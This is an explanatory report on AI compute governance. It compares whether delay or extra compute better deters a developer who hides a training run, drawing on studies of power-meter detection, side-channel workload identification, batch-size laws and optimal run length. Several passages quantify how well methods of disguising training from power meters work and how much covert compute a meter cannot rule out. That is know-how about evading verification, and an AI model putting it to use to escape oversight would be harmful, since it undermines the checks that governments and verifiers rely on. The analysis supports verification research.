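# Delay or extra compute: which cost deters a developer hiding an AI training run

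## What hiding a training run costs, and why time and compute differ

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. A training run is a long series of these adjustments. For the largest models, it occupies thousands of specialised AI chips for months. A project of that size leaves physical traces, which is one reason governments have begun to write rules around training runs, and why a developer who wants to break such a rule has to work to hide the run.

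### How big a run is

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, gives the formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10^15 operations per second and typical utilisation at 20% to 60%. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a narrower range, 30% to 50%, in *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data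 to move through memory or for other calculations to finish.

An analyst who knows the total and three of the four factors can calculate the fourth. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate that the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If utilisation was 40%, the run lasted roughly 67 days.

That total came from a different formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and about four more on the way back, when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. This formula estimates compute from the model and its training data, while N × L × H × U estimates it from the hardware used. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two.

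Wall-clock time is the calendar time from the start of a run to its end. A chip-month is one AI chip in use for one month, so 1,000 chips running for three months make 3,000 chip-months. Throughput is the amount of training data a set of chips processes per unit of time.

Developers have often raised several of these factors at once. Epoch AI finds that among the largest models since 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the number of chips by 1.7 and training time by 1.5. Training for longer is therefore an ordinary way to get more compute, though Erben and colleagues still put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months.

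### Why governments want to know, and how they could check

Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Developers can estimate it before they start, outsiders can check it to some extent, and because it tracks spending, a threshold set in operations mostly affects the richest developers. The AI Act sets such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The proxy is getting worse, as Erben and colleagues concede, because developers now get large gains from techniques outside the main training phase. They still rate it the best measure available before a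 model is released.

Rival states have a different motive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can confirm that the others are doing the same. Chips are the natural thing to monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that chips are physical objects, and so easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

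An evader is a developer or state that runs AI training which a rule forbids or requires it to declare. A verifier is an outside party that checks whether others follow the rule. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check: security features in chips that log their activity, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Inspectors can also visit data centres, and Erben and colleagues add identity checks on cloud customers, disclosure of large chip sales, and satellite images. Much of the technology does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research on those methods has advanced a good deal, while the methods that rely on people need less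 preparation.

### The reference run

To compare costs, this section uses a hypothetical reference run with round numbers: 20,000 chips for four months, or 80,000 chip-months. At an assumed price of $40,000 per installed chip, the chips cost $800 million.

The reference run uses about 8 × 10^25 operations, assuming chips as fast as the H100 and 40% utilisation. That is about eight times the AI Act's threshold and well within Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale training, which is thousands of chips running for multiple months. But it is smaller than the biggest recent runs. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

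The reference run's chip count and duration are both close to those reported for GPT-4. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or 74,000 to 82,000 chip-months. That is almost the same total as the reference run, although the A100 is an older chip with about a third of the H100's performance. OpenAI has not confirmed these second-hand figures.

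At the lower end, the main training phase in *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 23 days on at most 512 A100s and used roughly 235,000 chip-hours. This is about 320 chip-months, or 1/250 of the reference run. A project of that size could run in a small part of a data centre used mostly for other work, and the verification methods above are not aimed at runs this small.

### Paying in months or in computation

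Hiding a training run usually makes the training less efficient. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that anything an operator does to disguise the rhythm of training from power meters reduces throughput, learning efficiency, or both.

The slowdown factor, s, measures lost throughput as the number of times longer the same run takes on the same chips. With s = 2, the reference run processes the same data and performs the same number of operations, but at half the rate, so it takes eight months instead of four. Utilisation halves and duration doubles, so C stays the same.

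Lost learning efficiency is measured by a compute multiplier, m, the factor by which a run's training compute must increase to reach the same model quality. With m = 2, the chips may run at full speed, but the model learns less from each operation, so a model of fixed size needs twice as many tokens and twice the training compute. If a method of hiding has both effects, they multiply, so s = 1.5 and m = 2 together triple the chip-months.

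On an unchanged set of chips, the reference run ends four months late and uses 160,000 chip-months whether s = 2 or m = 2. But an evader who can get more chips can instead keep the original finishing date by running a larger cluster.

| Version of the reference run | Chips | Months | Chip-months | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 20,000 | 4 | 80,000 | $0.8 billion |
| Hidden, cost paid in months | 20,000 | 8 | 160,000 | $0.8 billion |
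| Hidden, cost paid in computation | 40,000 | 4 | 160,000 | $1.6 billion |

(The last row assumes that twice the chips give twice the throughput. Real clusters fall somewhat short of that.)

If hiding a run doubles either the time it takes or the computation it uses, the hidden run uses 160,000 chip-months in both cases, so a verifier who counts only chip-months would treat the two as equivalent. Whether either the delay or the extra computation deters an evader depends on who the evader is.

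If a firm's rivals release a new model every three weeks, a four-month delay puts its own model behind five more rival releases. A model that would have led the market in spring may be unremarkable by late summer. The firm might well spend another $800 million on chips to release on time, if a supplier will sell them. A penalty it can cover with money would therefore deter it less than a delay that money can't shorten, which could make the whole project pointless.

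A covert state project might have no competitors and no launch date, and want a certain capability for its own use. Waiting until month eight would add little expense beyond electricity and salaries. But another 20,000 chips may be out of reach, because export controls block the sale or because a purchase that large would draw the attention the project is trying to avoid. Such a project would accept the delay and keep its cluster as it is, so the doubling in time that might stop the firm would hardly deter it.

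Both cases are deliberately extreme, and most real evaders would fall between them. A state in a military competition has rivals too, and a firm may have chips to spare in one quarter and none in the next.

### Four prices

Judging whether a penalty deters means putting a price on four things: chips, money, lateness and detection.

This section considers chips first because an evader cannot always buy more of them and has other uses for those it already owns. Transformer reports an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, that a run of 10^27 operations in 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You called that prospect "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. A hidden run that lasts twice as long keeps its chips from such work for twice as long, even if the evader buys no more chips.

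The monetary cost is what the evader spends on buying or renting chips and on buildings, electricity and staff. It is the easiest of the four costs to estimate and, for a rich developer, often the least worrying.

Competition from rivals is one of two reasons that delay hurts a developer, and Transformer's account of GPT-5 gives some idea of how much it matters. OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but under intense market pressure it released one in summer 2025 that had used less pretraining (the main, data-heavy phase of training) than its predecessor. The episode shows a leading developer choosing a smaller run over a later one, but it is weak evidence for any particular price per month of delay, because cheaper ways of improving models had also appeared and contributed to the decision.

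The other part of lateness would exist even without rivals. Chips and training methods improve during a run, but the run is largely stuck with the ones it started with. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the training method uses it. The rate of progress, g, is the yearly exponential growth rate of effective compute per dollar, from better chips and better methods together; a g of 0.7 means that a dollar buys about twice as much effective compute each year. A long enough run loses to one that starts later with better chips and methods. The duration at which this happens is the optimal run length, which equals 1/g in the simplest model.

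A patient evader has more reason to fear detection than any other consequence of hiding a run. Exposure, the accumulated chance that a verifier detects a hidden run before it ends, rises with every month in which someone might read a meter, question an engineer or receive a tip. A developer who uses extra compute instead of taking longer avoids this added exposure, but may leave a second large chip order for someone to find.

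## Separating extra running time from extra computation

Researchers usually report the penalty for hiding a training run as a percentage, but the percentages measure different things. Cutting a cluster's speed by 60% makes the run take 2.5 times as long, while adding 60% to the running time makes it take 1.6 times as long. If the model needs 60% more data, the run requires more computation, but the chips may be working at full speed throughout. An analyst has to convert each figure into a slowdown factor, s, or a compute multiplier, m, before comparing it with another.

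### Converting a reported overhead

Suppose a cluster processes r₀ training tokens per second in an ordinary run and r tokens per second in a hidden one. Kimpson and colleagues define the throughput cost of hiding, c, as the extra wall-clock time per token:

c = r₀/r − 1, which gives s = 1 + c

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead report a throughput penalty, p, which is the fall in tokens per second:

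p = 1 − r/r₀, which gives s = 1/(1 − p)

The two definitions nearly agree for small slowdowns, since a 5% loss of speed adds 5.3% to the running time. They differ widely for large ones. A 50% loss doubles the running time, and a 69.3% loss, the highest that Gargiulo and Kulp report, adds 226% to it. Someone comparing that 69.3% with a 159% increase in running time would probably think the 159% was much worse, although it is the smaller slowdown.

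Learning cost concerns data instead of speed. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. If ordinary training reaches a certain loss after D₀ tokens and hidden training needs D tokens to get there, the learning cost k is the extra data as a fraction of D₀:

k = D/D₀ − 1, which gives m = 1 + k

Both factors multiply chip-months. If the ordinary run uses N chips for T months, a hidden run of the same quality needs N′ chips for T′ months, where

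N′ × T′ = s × m × N × T

The run lasts s × m × T months if the number of chips is fixed, or needs s × m × N chips if the finishing date is fixed.

The two factors still differ in one way for a verifier, since only m raises the total number of operations. Setting m = 1.93 increases a run from 6 × 10^24 operations to about 1.2 × 10^25, above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If s = 1.93 instead, the run takes just as long on the same chips but still uses 6 × 10^24 operations, so it stays under the threshold.

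### What hiding cost in experiments

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a data centre and tested eight ways of disguising training from a power meter outside the operator's control. They ran four of the eight on a real A100 chip to measure throughput, but did not measure it for the other four.

Two of the four evasion methods added 159% and 356% to the running time at the settings that worked best against simple detectors. One harsher setting added 375%, so s, the running time as a multiple of the original, ranged from about 2.6 to 4.75. Even with these slowdowns, the more capable detector that Kimpson and colleagues built found most of the training.

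Only one approach hid a large part of the training from that detector. It didn't reduce throughput, but the model learned less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of web text, three times for each version of the approach, then measured how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same final loss. Ordinary training needed only about 109 million tokens to match one version, so that version used 267% more (give or take 33 percentage points). It needed about 207 million to match another, which used 93% more (give or take 6). When they tuned the training settings separately for the hidden and ordinary runs, the 93% fell to 81%. They didn't retune the first version, so poor settings may account for some of its 267%.

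The version with 93% overhead was also harder to detect than the one with 267%. A verifier should therefore plan around the lower range, with m between about 1.8 and 1.9, because an evader would have no reason to accept more overhead for worse concealment.

It is uncertain how well these numbers apply to a large run. Llama 3.1 405B has about 13,500 times as many parameters as the model in the experiment. Kimpson and colleagues used one dataset and a limited search over possible schedules, and they leave open whether the learning penalty holds at the largest scale. They also mention an untested option that would not reduce throughput; its costs would be equipment, upkeep and wasted electricity. Neither s nor m includes these costs, so an analyst would have to add them separately.

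Gargiulo and Kulp ran all their experiments on real hardware, but at a small scale. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded the current while it ran 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They tested four ways of making training look like ordinary use of a model. For the four models whose penalties they list, training throughput fell by 28.1% to 69.3%, so s ranged from 1.39 to 3.26.

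One method's penalty was 56% on the smallest of the four models and 28% on the largest, while another's was around 40% on all of them. The first method's lower penalty on the largest model may be due to its size, but that model also has a different internal design, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Gargiulo and Kulp compared each hidden run with full fine-tuning, which further trains all the parameters of an existing model. They measured tokens per second but not how much the model learned from each token. They note that, for at least one of their methods, the evader also gives up some freedom in what the training can change. So m is unknown in these experiments and may well be above 1, in which case the total penalty is larger than the throughput penalty alone.

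Applied to the reference run of 20,000 chips for four months, the measured costs come out as follows.

| Source | Reported cost | Factor | Months on 20,000 chips | Extra chips to finish in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, lowest | 28.1% less throughput | s = 1.39 | 5.6 | 7,800 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, highest | 69.3% less throughput | s = 3.26 | 13.0 | 45,100 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 159% more time per token | s = 2.59 | 10.4 | 31,800 |
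| Kimpson and colleagues, retuned | 81% more data | m = 1.81 | 7.2 | 16,200 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 93% more data | m = 1.93 | 7.7 | 18,600 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 267% more data | m = 3.67 | 14.7 | 53,400 |

(The last column assumes that throughput rises in proportion to the number of chips.)

### Buying back the time

With m = 1.93, the reference run needs 154,400 chip-months instead of 80,000. It takes 7.7 months on the original 20,000 chips. Adding 10,000 chips cuts that to a little over five months, and adding 18,600 cuts it to the original four months.

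The chips process as many tokens per second with this kind of hiding as without it. But an evader who can't get more chips still finishes almost four months late, as if the cluster had run at about half speed.

How easily an evader can buy back those months depends on how long new chips take to arrive. Epoch AI made rough estimates in 2025 for different sizes of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
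|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | close to none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

At the assumed $40,000 each, 18,600 chips cost about $740 million, and an order that size would take around six months to arrive, which is longer than the unhidden run would have lasted. If the evader orders the chips on the day the run begins, the original cluster will have done 120,000 of the 154,400 chip-months by the time they arrive. The enlarged cluster finishes the rest in under four weeks, so the run takes 6.9 months instead of 7.7, and the $740 million saves about 25 days. To finish when the unhidden run would have, the evader has to order the chips half a year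 before the run starts, and has to know by then how much hiding will lengthen the run.

xAI built its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been more typical. But an evader can hardly count on repeating that in secret, because satellite images can reveal a building site of that size and chip sales records can reveal the purchase.

A developer hiding a small run can add chips almost immediately to avoid a delay. *EngGPT2*'s main training phase used at most 512 chips. With m = 1.93, a run of that size would need around 480 more to finish on time, and Epoch AI notes that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips at a few days' notice. A firm that already owns a large fleet can also move chips from other work without waiting for a delivery. For both developers, s and m are close to interchangeable.

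### Steps that have to happen in order

An evader with unlimited chips still can't shorten a run indefinitely, because training steps must run one after another. In each step, the cluster averages the parameter adjustments computed from a batch of examples, then updates the parameters. The next step needs the updated parameters, so it can't begin until the update is finished. Developers usually make use of more chips by splitting a larger batch among them, hoping that larger batches will reduce the number of steps.

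Enlarging the batch works well at first. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best adjustment to the model, and a larger one averages out the noise, so each adjustment can safely be bigger. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch again uses twice the computation per step for almost no gain.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula:

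(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes on the way. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that level with any amount of data per step, and E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it in any number of steps. No run can achieve both minimums at once, because (S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1. For example, a run that takes 1.25 times the minimum steps needs five times the minimum data, since 0.25 × 4 = 1, and a run that takes five times the minimum steps needs only 1.25 times the minimum data.

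McCandlish and colleagues call E_min/S_min the critical batch size. A run that uses exactly this batch size takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. If the reference run sits at that point, and if the number of chips rises and falls with the batch size while each step takes the same time, the formula gives these alternatives:

| Steps (S/S_min) | Data (E/E_min) | Months | Chips | Chip-months |
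|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

A developer that trains more slowly therefore needs less compute. Compared with the four-month run, it could train the same model over ten months with a quarter of the chips and 37.5% fewer chip-months. To finish in two and a half months, it would need four times as many chips and two and a half times the chip-months.

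By the same formula, an evader with m = 1.93 would need at least 18,600 extra chips to get back to four months. That minimum applies if doubling the chips doubles the speed, which is nearly true only when the batch is far below its critical size. If the evader's batch starts at a tenth of the critical size, the evader needs 22,600 extra chips. If it starts at a quarter, the evader needs 30,300. If it starts at the critical size, the whole cluster would have to grow to about 550,000 chips, so in practice the evader can't recover the time by adding chips.

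These numbers are rough. McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on tasks ranging from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, and claimed only that it predicts the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. Kimpson and colleagues used the same theory to predict a learning cost of 163% for the version they measured at 267%.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this with a one-billion-parameter model and reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. A developer with spare chips may therefore be able to shorten a run more than a fixed batch size would allow.

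At the patient end, the 2018 formula is too generous. It implies that smaller batches always save data, all the way down to a batch of one. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that this contradicts experience with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, where the best batch size grows with the amount of data. He proposes a different law for the loss L:

L = L₀ + A/P^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

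Here P is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to data. For a given amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps. Using too small a batch or too few steps raises the loss, so the best batch size lies in between. The law, fitted to 246 training configurations, implies that the best batch size grows by a factor of about 1.5 each time the data doubles.

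Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They studied models of up to one billion parameters under a training schedule now common among large developers, which keeps the size of the adjustments to the model steady for most of the run. As the number of steps rises, the data needed to reach a given loss first falls and then rises. They also find that below a certain batch size, the model never reaches that loss.

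Waiting longer saves compute only until the batch shrinks to its most data-efficient size. An evader who shrinks it further would lose both time and compute. The 37.5% saving in the table is available only if the smaller batch is still above that size.

### When hiding leaves only a share of the chips

Some overheads limit the share of capacity that a hidden run can use. A power meter measures energy, and the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. The same electricity use is therefore consistent with a range of computation, the top of which may be well above what the operator declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the companion to their work on detecting training, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how large the undeclared part could be.

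One estimate of how much extra computation a developer could hide takes the smaller of two limits, expressed as a fraction of the machine's capacity. The first is the amount of extra computation whose energy could pass as part of the declared work. The second is the amount that fits into the chip time the declared work leaves free. Energy measurements from A100 chips give a worst case of 1.16, so a power reading alone rules out very little extra computation. The fraction can exceed 1 because the estimate counts capacity in the number format of the declared work, and chips run faster in some other formats.

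For training, 1.16 is probably too pessimistic. Kimpson and colleagues consider it highly likely that a large hidden training run would use 16-bit numbers, and under that assumption the worst case falls to 0.66. Both figures are upper limits on what the meter can't rule out, and an evader might not be able to reach them. In a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of its capacity.

Under the strictest conditions, the share falls to 0.059. The verifier must then confirm the number format of the declared work and repeat that work on its own hardware at a known clock speed. It must also assume that the hidden work resembles the model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chips never cool to an idle state. No deployable method yet exists for observing the clock speed from outside, and without one, repeating the declared work leaves the share at around 1.

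The slowdown is 1 divided by the hidden run's share of the chips. If a hidden run gets 5.9% of a 20,000-chip cluster, it has 1,180 chips and takes 17 times as long as it would on the whole cluster, or more than five and a half years. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, the same share is 11,800 chips, and the run takes 6.8 months. The same limit would therefore end the project for the owner of the small cluster but delay the owner of the large fleet by less than three months.

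These figures may understate the verifier's problem, because they treat the share as a share of chips. Kimpson and colleagues measure it against the chips' peak speed, and the reference run reaches only 40% of peak. At that utilisation, 5.9% of peak capacity equals the output of almost 15% of the chips. The run on the small cluster would then take about 27 months, and the large fleet could supply the equivalent of 29,500 chips, more than the reference run needs. The fleet figures are an extrapolation, because Kimpson and colleagues offer no limit for a whole facility and measured only one model of chip. If the measured share held across 200,000 chips, even the strictest version of the check would not delay the run.

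## Finding the longest training run worth making

On 5.9% of its cluster, the reference run would take more than five and a half years, and no sensible developer would start a hidden run that long. At recent rates of progress, a developer who waited two years and then began with newer chips and training methods would finish more than three years sooner than one who started immediately. Beyond the optimal run length, the delay from hiding therefore stops growing in proportion to the slowdown.

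### The trade-off between starting early and starting late

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated where that length lies. Their article, which Epoch AI published and last amended in May 2026, considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much training compute as possible by a deadline T. The developer picks a day S to buy chips and start the run, which then lasts L = T − S. Chips improve steadily, so the computing speed that a dollar buys at time t is

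H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

where H₀ is the speed per dollar today and g is the yearly rate of improvement. A run that starts on day S keeps that day's chips until the end. Its total computation per dollar is therefore

H(S) × L = H₀ × e^(gT) × L × e^(−gL)

The deadline fixes H₀ × e^(gT), so the developer chooses L to maximize L × e^(−gL). A longer run gives the chips more time to work, which raises the first factor, but the developer has to buy them earlier, when they are worse, which lowers the second. The derivative, (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), is positive when L is below 1/g and negative when L is above it, so the best length is 1/g.

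For chips alone, Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years, which makes g = 0.281 and the best run about 3.6 years long. They then added two other things that improve while a developer waits. Training methods get more efficient, at a rate of 0.541 a year according to Hernandez and Brown's 2020 work on image recognition. Budgets also grew between 2010 and 2022 at a rate of about 1.03 a year, which is nearly a tripling each year and the fastest of the three rates.

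| What improves with waiting | When the developer buys chips | Optimal run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | At the start | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | At the start | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | At the start | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | At the start and during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | At the start | 6.5 months |

A growing budget shortens the best run only if the developer has to spend all the money on the first day. If it can add chips during the run, it has no reason to wait for the money, and the best length with improving chips and a growing budget returns to 3.6 years. Methods are harder to change partway through, and Sevilla and colleagues assume they are more or less fixed once a run begins. When methods improve as well as chips and budgets, the best length is therefore still only 10.2 months, even if the developer can add chips.

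The second row applies to an evader whose chips and methods improve while its budget stays fixed. The rows with rising budgets apply to a firm that attracts more investment every year.

Sevilla and colleagues expect their figures for the longest worthwhile run to be too high, if anything. Nobody knows exactly when better chips or methods will arrive, which makes it unwise to commit money to one long project. Large clusters also break down often. A developer who rents chips can wait until shortly before the deadline and then briefly use many more of them, so the model doesn't apply to small rented runs.

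### The 2025 update

Epoch AI recalculated the optimum in 2025 with newer estimates. Methods were improving by a factor of 3 a year and the price-performance of chips by a factor of 1.35. To turn yearly factors into a rate, take their natural logarithms and add them:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

The optimal run length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left rising budgets out of this version because developers can now, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way.

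Ordinary runs are getting closer to this limit. Among 38 of the largest language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that pace, the leading runs would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. It found slower growth, a factor of 1.2 a year, in a wider group of notable models going back to 2010.

A developer loses little by missing the optimal run length by several months in either direction. With g = 1.40 and a fixed deadline, the optimum is 8.6 months. For the same money, a four-month run gets 80% as much effective compute as the optimal run, a one-year run gets 94%, a sixteen-month run gets 78%, and a two-year run gets 46%.

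### A test against real training runs

In 2023, a research project mentored by Epoch AI staff compared the model with records of past runs. Of the 746 runs in its dataset, 95 were documented well enough to use. The longest of these lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the shortest limit the model gave at the time, 5.4 months, but none of the others.

The records contained little evidence that developers choose run lengths the way the model assumes. On average, developers used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years, which gave them about half the computing speed per dollar of the best chips. If developers were trading run length against chip quality, shorter runs should have used better chips than longer runs in the same year, but they generally didn't. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress in hardware and software was too unpredictable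 to plan around. The project was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribes past decisions, but still considered the longer limits plausible.

Epoch AI conceded part of the criticism in its reply. It believed that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. It still expected an upper limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and methods kept improving at their recent speed.

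This is a serious objection to using the model to predict how long firms will train, but a less serious one to using it to judge an evader. Firms have kept to run lengths at which a few months more or less hardly matter, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a developer would do if hiding stretched a run to three years. At that length, starting later is much better, and the evader can see that without an accurate forecast.

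The uneven arrival of new chips is a bigger difficulty. The model assumes smooth progress, but Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year throughout, the longest run worth making would have been 10.4 months in the slow period and 6.7 months in the fast one. An evader considering a long run would therefore gain most from waiting when a new generation of chips is about to arrive, and might gain nothing from newer chips for a year after buying that generation.

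Epoch AI estimates that chips improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 35% in its earlier update. The newer figure shortens the longest run worth making only from 8.6 to 8.0 months. The calculations below keep the 2025 rates because uncertainty about methods has a much larger effect.

### How fast training methods improve

If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, the longest training run worth making is 12.1 months when methods improve by a factor of 2 a year and 5.7 months when they improve by a factor of 6. If methods stop improving, it is 40 months. Tadepalli (2026) needed the rate at which methods improve for a model of AI systems speeding up AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He found that existing estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input he used.

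The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures capability on a single scale that combines scores from many tests. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but its results for different families of models range from 1 to 50.

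*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate in the range. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far and measures how quickly the compute required falls. One way of averaging the results gives a factor of about 60 a year, but the choice of average matters a great deal. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, reports a median of 16 and an overall best guess of 20 from the same work.

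Ho's review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), estimates a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. He includes gains from post-training (refining a model after its main training phase), which most estimates capture poorly. He doesn't place much trust in the number. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the datasets are small, and one of his earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

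A factor of 10 a year would also imply, as Ho points out, that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a language model released almost six years earlier. Yet the two are not very different in design.

Part of the explanation may be that some methods help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. In its experiments, led by Hans Gundlach, transformers were about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. The advantage grew as developers built bigger models, so measured efficiency could rise for years after transformers were invented. By this account, the change from LSTMs to transformers produced 72% of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale,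 and a correction to the balance between model size and training data produced most of the rest.

That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and the paper applies their trend to runs of 10^23. It also takes its figure for improvements in training data from earlier literature instead of measuring them.

Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Apart from the transformer and that one correction, he thinks improvements to the core training algorithm have added up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. His figure doesn't include better data or techniques for handling longer texts, both of which he considers important. Byrnes says he is not remotely an expert and wrote the piece quickly.

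A public competition offers cleaner evidence at small scale. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100 chips, and every record is fully documented. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach compared these records with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019 and found improvement by a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held constant. Including better data and better use of it raised the factor to about 2.2. Gundlach also found that almost all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer operations, with running them faster contributing only a factor of about 1.1. In this competition, at least, progress measured in compute translated almost directly into shorter runs.

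| Estimate | Yearly improvement in methods | Optimal run length, with chips improving by 1.35 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithm only | 1.3 | 21.3 months |
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6 | 15.6 months |
| Gundlach, with data gains | 2.2 | 11.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 3 | 8.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 5.7 months |
| Ho | 10 | 4.6 months |
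| MIRI | 60 | 2.7 months |

(The optimal lengths apply the formula 1/g to each estimate.)

These estimates measure different things, and the right one depends on what the evader wants. If it wants a model as good as one that already exists, the higher estimates are more relevant, because it can benefit from everything that makes catching up easier, including training on text that stronger models produced. If it wants to match or beat the most advanced models, it can't get there by copying other models.

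An evader who waits but keeps the run the same size doesn't benefit from gains that come from scaling up. If half of the measured progress comes from an old invention whose advantage grows in larger runs, a developer who postpones an 80,000-chip-month run by a year doesn't get that half. But Ho notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data was still making runs of a given size more productive. A factor of 3 is a reasonable middle value for an evader, and any important calculation is worth repeating with 1.3 and 10.

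### What a slowdown costs an evader

The following application to hidden runs is this section's own calculation, not a result from Epoch AI. The answer depends on whether the evader has a fixed deadline or a fixed target.

Suppose a covert project must have its model ready by a certain date. If hiding slows training by a factor s, the chips do 1/s as much work, and the developer maximises (L/s) × e^(−gL). Dividing by a constant doesn't move the peak, so the best training length is still 1/g. A compute multiplier m has the same effect. With a fixed deadline and a fixed set of chips, time and compute penalties are therefore equivalent, since both leave the finish date unchanged and make the model worse by the same amount.

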